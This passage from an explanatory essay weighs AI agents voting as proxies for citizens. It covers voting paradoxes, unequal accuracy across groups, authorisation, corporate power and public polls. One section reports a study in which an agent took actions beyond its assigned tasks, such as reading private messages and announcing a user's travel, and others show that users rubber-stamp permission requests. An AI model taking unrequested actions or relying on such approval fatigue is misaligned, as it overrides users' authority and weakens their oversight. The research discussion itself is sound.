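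| | Cut taxes | Run more buses | Borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | Yes | No | No |
| Jana | No | Yes | No |
| Karim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority has chosen an impossible budget. Legislators avoid this by bargaining and by voting on a budget as a whole. Defenders of proxies can say that the agents could do the same, and that ordinary referendums share this weakness. Both points are fair, but an agent that bargains has to know what its user would give up, and the Stanford students' agents were bad at that.

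*The AI Democracy Dilemma* makes a broader objection. AI could make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent, turning an occasional safety valve into routine "Automated Plebiscites" with little debate behind them. Tantum, in *Democracy on Mars 3*, suggests that agents could report back to voters on the reasons for decisions. This would help voters who read the reports, but someone without time to vote on 200 measures may not read an explanation of each one.

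**More equal turnout.** Schneier and Sanders hope that equal access to proxies would give poorer citizens a more equal say. The effect would depend on who uses them. Suppose two districts have 1,000 voters each. Everyone in Northside supports a measure, and everyone in Southside, which is poorer, opposes it. When people vote for themselves, 700 vote in Northside and 400 in Southside. Proxies are right 80% of the time in Northside but only 65% in Southside. This gap is invented, but it runs in the same direction as those in the Brazilian and Columbia studies.

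| | Northside's net votes | Southside's net votes | Southside's weight compared with Northside's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People vote for themselves | 700 | 400 | 57% |
| Proxies vote only for those who stay at home | 880 | 580 | 66% |
| Proxies vote for everyone | 600 | 300 | 50% |

Each wrong vote cancels a right one, so 600 proxies with 65% accuracy add only 180 net votes in Southside. Proxies make the result more equal if only non-voters use them, but less equal if everyone does. A state would struggle to limit them to non-voters, since anyone could qualify by not voting.

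Random selection is another way to give people a more equal chance of a say. Hélène Landemore, who helped propose the investor assembly, has also argued for "mini-publics", the equivalent assemblies for citizens, as *AI and Democratic Publics* recounts. Members speak for themselves, so nobody has to predict their views. But very few citizens get a seat, while a proxy would be available to all of them.

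Schneier and Sanders say that everyone in a complex society has already spent a lifetime leaving important decisions to "a faceless machine". Many voters also know little about their representative and follow a party. An agent that had interviewed these voters might well know more about their views than the party does.

Unlike an AI proxy, a party decides in its own name and in public, so opponents can attack its record and voters can vote it out. An AI proxy's decision counts as the user's own, which leaves nobody to vote out. People who disliked the result would have to persuade millions of users to change their settings, without knowing which users to approach. This objection seems stronger than the comparison it answers. It applies less to delegates with a declared bias, like those planned for ENS DAO.

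### The case against AI proxies

**Predicting a person's preferences does not authorise an agent to act on them.** Low and Duys, who built Habermolt, agree that learning what someone would prefer is "a long way from holding a mandate ...". The usual reply is that the user gives a general permission. This has some force, because a user who gave it freely can't complain much about an honest mistake.

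The permission may still rest on a false belief about the agent. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) let people choose which of two AI agents, Prompt-AI or Data-AI, would make choices for them. Most participants (82%) picked the agent they expected to match their own choices at least as well as the other. But those who picked Prompt-AI believed on average that it matched their choices better, when in fact Data-AI did. Better information could correct such mistakes.

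It couldn't make an election office accept a general permission in place of the voter's own decision. Only a change in the law could do that, and the dispute is then about whether the law should change.

**People may not yet have a preference to predict.** Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that preferences depend on how and where someone asks for them. People may answer differently in secret, where they are protected from pressure, than in public, where they are accountable for what they say, and neither answer is obviously the real one. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI to help people discover and reconsider their views, but they call its use for binding decisions dangerously misguided.

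A good agent could help its user form a view instead of guessing one. Tantum imagines an adviser telling a voter who wants lower taxes and better schools that the two may conflict, then asking which matters more. This answers the objection for any voter who has the conversation. By the end, however, the voter has decided and can simply give an instruction, whereas the proposal saves time by having the agent act without that conversation.

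**People may lose the habit of judging.** Schneier and Sanders share this worry, writing that few people mind having forgotten how to drive a horse and buggy, but that forgetting how to do democracy would be worse. There is little evidence of such a loss, since no study has followed voters who used proxies for years. Most people also get little practice now, because they vote only every year or two. An agent that asked hard questions, as some of the Stanford students' agents did, could give them more. The risk is greatest with an agent that acts alone, because its user gets no practice at judging.

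**Citizens may owe one another their own decision.** A vote helps to impose a law on other people. A woman who loses her business because of a ballot measure might accept the result if her neighbours had considered the measure, but feel wronged if most of them had never heard of it. The Spanish journalist Bollero (2026) similarly argues in *Que la IA no vote por ti* that the vote should be non-transferable.

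One reply is that many voters give their choice no thought. They may vote from habit or pick the first name on the list, and no democracy disqualifies them. A legal test therefore can't depend on how carefully people vote, but the moral claim still holds, because a law can tolerate carelessness without helping people avoid the decision altogether. A careless voter has also still made a choice, and a neighbour can ask her to explain it. If an agent voted for her without being asked, she might not even know how it voted.

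**AI companies would gain power.** Low and Duys warn that if users never return to correct their agents, the agents come to reflect the firm that built the underlying model. Even if the firm doesn't intend to influence a result, the errors its agents share could be enough to shift it.

Defenders of proxies can point out that newspapers and social media companies already influence elections. But readers can ignore an editorial, whereas an agent acting alone doesn't need to persuade anyone. The more promising reply is to spread the power. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks agents could protect citizens from manipulation and help them organise against companies and governments, if democratic states support open and decentralised access to the best models. But Lazar (2025) also holds that setting the agenda, forming a common will and making the definitive choice "cannot be outsourced without undermining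 what makes them worthwhile". Open models would reduce any one company's power but wouldn't answer that objection.

### A proxy that is always right

A proposal on the Canton of Geneva's *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?* describes a future AI proxy, a digital twin that would vote exactly as the citizen would. Before voting, it would tell the citizen how it was going to vote and why, and the citizen could correct it.

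For people who would have voted anyway, such proxies would produce the same result as an ordinary election. Anyone who thinks voting is only a way of collecting preferences has little reason to object. Tantum says AI representatives would go a long way towards this ideal, but adds that most democratic theorists find it incomplete because they think democracy should also bring communities together and create mutual respect.

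Perfect accuracy is harder to define for people who would not have voted, and these are the people proxies would bring into the count. If a man will spend election day fishing, the correct prediction is that he won't vote. To vote for him, the proxy has to predict how he would vote if he went to the polling station. That may depend on whether he reads a leaflet on the way or talks to his sister, so there may be no single correct answer.

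Even complete knowledge of everyone's preferences would not reveal one collective will, because the winner can depend on how votes are counted. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three candidates. Four voters prefer *a* to *b* to *c*, two prefer *b* to *c* to *a*, and one prefers *c* to *b* to *a*. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, *a* is elected with four. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, *b* beats *a* by 9 points to 8. Human elections have the same problem, but it undermines the idea that a machine could simply determine what the people want.

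Perfect proxies would also be dangerous to keep, since a stolen copy would reveal its user's vote with certainty. A government might also see no need for millions of agents if one computer could calculate the result. Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer called Multivac briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country. They warn that a ruler who claimed to know perfectly what the people want could silence opponents in the people's name. Citizens can prove such a ruler wrong in an election, but only if they still make the decision themselves on the day.

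The last problem is that a user who leaves all political thinking to the proxy might, over time, have no opinions for it to predict. The proxy is accurate because its user has opinions, formed by arguing and by living with the results of earlier votes. Without those opinions, its predictions could be tested only against what it had already told the user.

Better technology would therefore deal with some objections and leave others untouched.

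| Objection | Would better technology remove it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong guesses about individuals | Largely, where they have a settled view |
| Less accurate votes for some groups | Yes, if developers could test each group separately |
| Misleading wording that sways many agents at once | Partly |
| Power of AI companies | Partly, through open models and outside audits |
| Loss of secrecy | No, accurate predictions make it worse |
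| No authorisation for the particular act | No |
| Views that people form only by taking part | No |
| Loss of practice in judging | No, a reliable agent gives people less reason to check |
| A duty to decide for oneself | No |

### Whether confirmation solves the problem

Requiring the user's approval before the agent acts answers the objection that the user hasn't authorised the particular act. Whether it also restores the user's judgement depends on how people respond to approval requests from software, and several studies from 2026 are discouraging.

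Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 11 actions that were needed for the tasks participants had assigned and seven that went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. The third group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

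| Group | People | Excessive actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Model decided when to ask | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 133 of 199 (67%) |

Some approvals were sensible. For example, 30 of the 34 people in the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as "excessive". Without that call, the group's rate falls to 32%. The third group's rate covers only actions for which people had chosen "ask", and Yan added some of its members after the random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable. The study also used an imaginary day. Still, people approved many actions they had never requested, and they felt in control whichever system they used.

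People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most of them evidently did not want to give the agent general permission, even for ordinary errands. But when the agent asked, they often approved whatever it proposed.

Repetition seems to make this worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check that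 it sells as part of the product, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own code. Voters also differ from testers, but if their attention faded at anything like this rate, they would barely review the last items on a 200-item ballot.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a job. Some of those rejections may just be requests for small changes, but people evidently examine one substantial proposal more carefully than a long series of small ones. A voter might likewise pay more attention to one page explaining the agent's reasoning on five measures than to five separate buttons.

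People also tend to accept an AI's answer when they are trying to reason for themselves. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) study what they call cognitive surrender, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) defines as accepting an AI's answers uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. They gave participants puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong, and some participants could consult a chatbot that sometimes gave faulty answers. Across 1,372 people and more than 9,500 trials, participants accepted the faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it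 was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

In a third experiment, with 450 people, half could earn 20 cents and learned at once whether each answer was right. The rate at which people rejected faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Voters don't get such feedback, because nobody can tell them the next day whether they voted correctly.

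Puzzles are an imperfect guide to politics. A voter with firm views on abortion would notice at once if the agent picked the wrong side, but she might not notice a mistake on a water board bond issue, where she has no opinion and the agent is guessing most. If the agent got ten of 200 votes wrong and she overruled about a fifth of its mistakes, eight wrong votes would still go through with her approval.

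*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people deciding what to let an agent do care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened. A vote cast by secret ballot is hard to undo or check, so people have to rely more on approving the action beforehand than they do when an agent manages their calendar or inbox.

A better way for an agent to ask for approval would be to explain the water bond, ask the voter what she thinks and reveal its prediction only after she has chosen. If her choice differs from the prediction, the agent can ask why. Her choice would be the instruction, and the prediction would only help to catch a mistake. This takes her longer than tapping "approve", but she would spend most of the extra time deciding how to vote.

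### What the public thinks

Americans seem much less willing to accept political help from AI than other kinds of advice. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) surveyed 1,082 US adult citizens in April and found that 8% would allow AI tools to recommend how people should vote, while 73% would not. For investment advice, 39% were in favour and 34% against, and 18% supported allowing AI to give definitive medical diagnoses and treatment plans. Responses were milder in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, which asked people how they felt about using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate in the 2026 midterms. In that survey, 63% were uncomfortable and 36% were at least somewhat comfortable.

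One poll appears to point the other way. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power* (2025) surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. It reported that 41% favoured giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions and 49% opposed it. The question, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025), began "If AI continues to improve" and proposed taking power away from "most human lawmakers". Some of the support may reflect dislike of lawmakers. The question was also about one central system, which is very different from having an agent of one's own.

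None of these polls asked whether an AI should cast a person's own vote, but attitudes to other decisions suggest that many people would want the last word. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 Americans who had already used AI about 45 everyday tasks. They were often happy for an agent to do most of the work, provided they stayed involved or kept final authority. People who feared that automation would make a task less fulfilling wanted less automation.

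Public opinion about AI proxies matters in elections because the losers have to accept the result. If most voters think an AI shouldn't even recommend a candidate, a party that lost narrowly to votes cast by AI proxies could easily persuade its supporters that the election was illegitimate. But public opinion can't settle whether using AI proxies is right, and it may change as people get used to agents.
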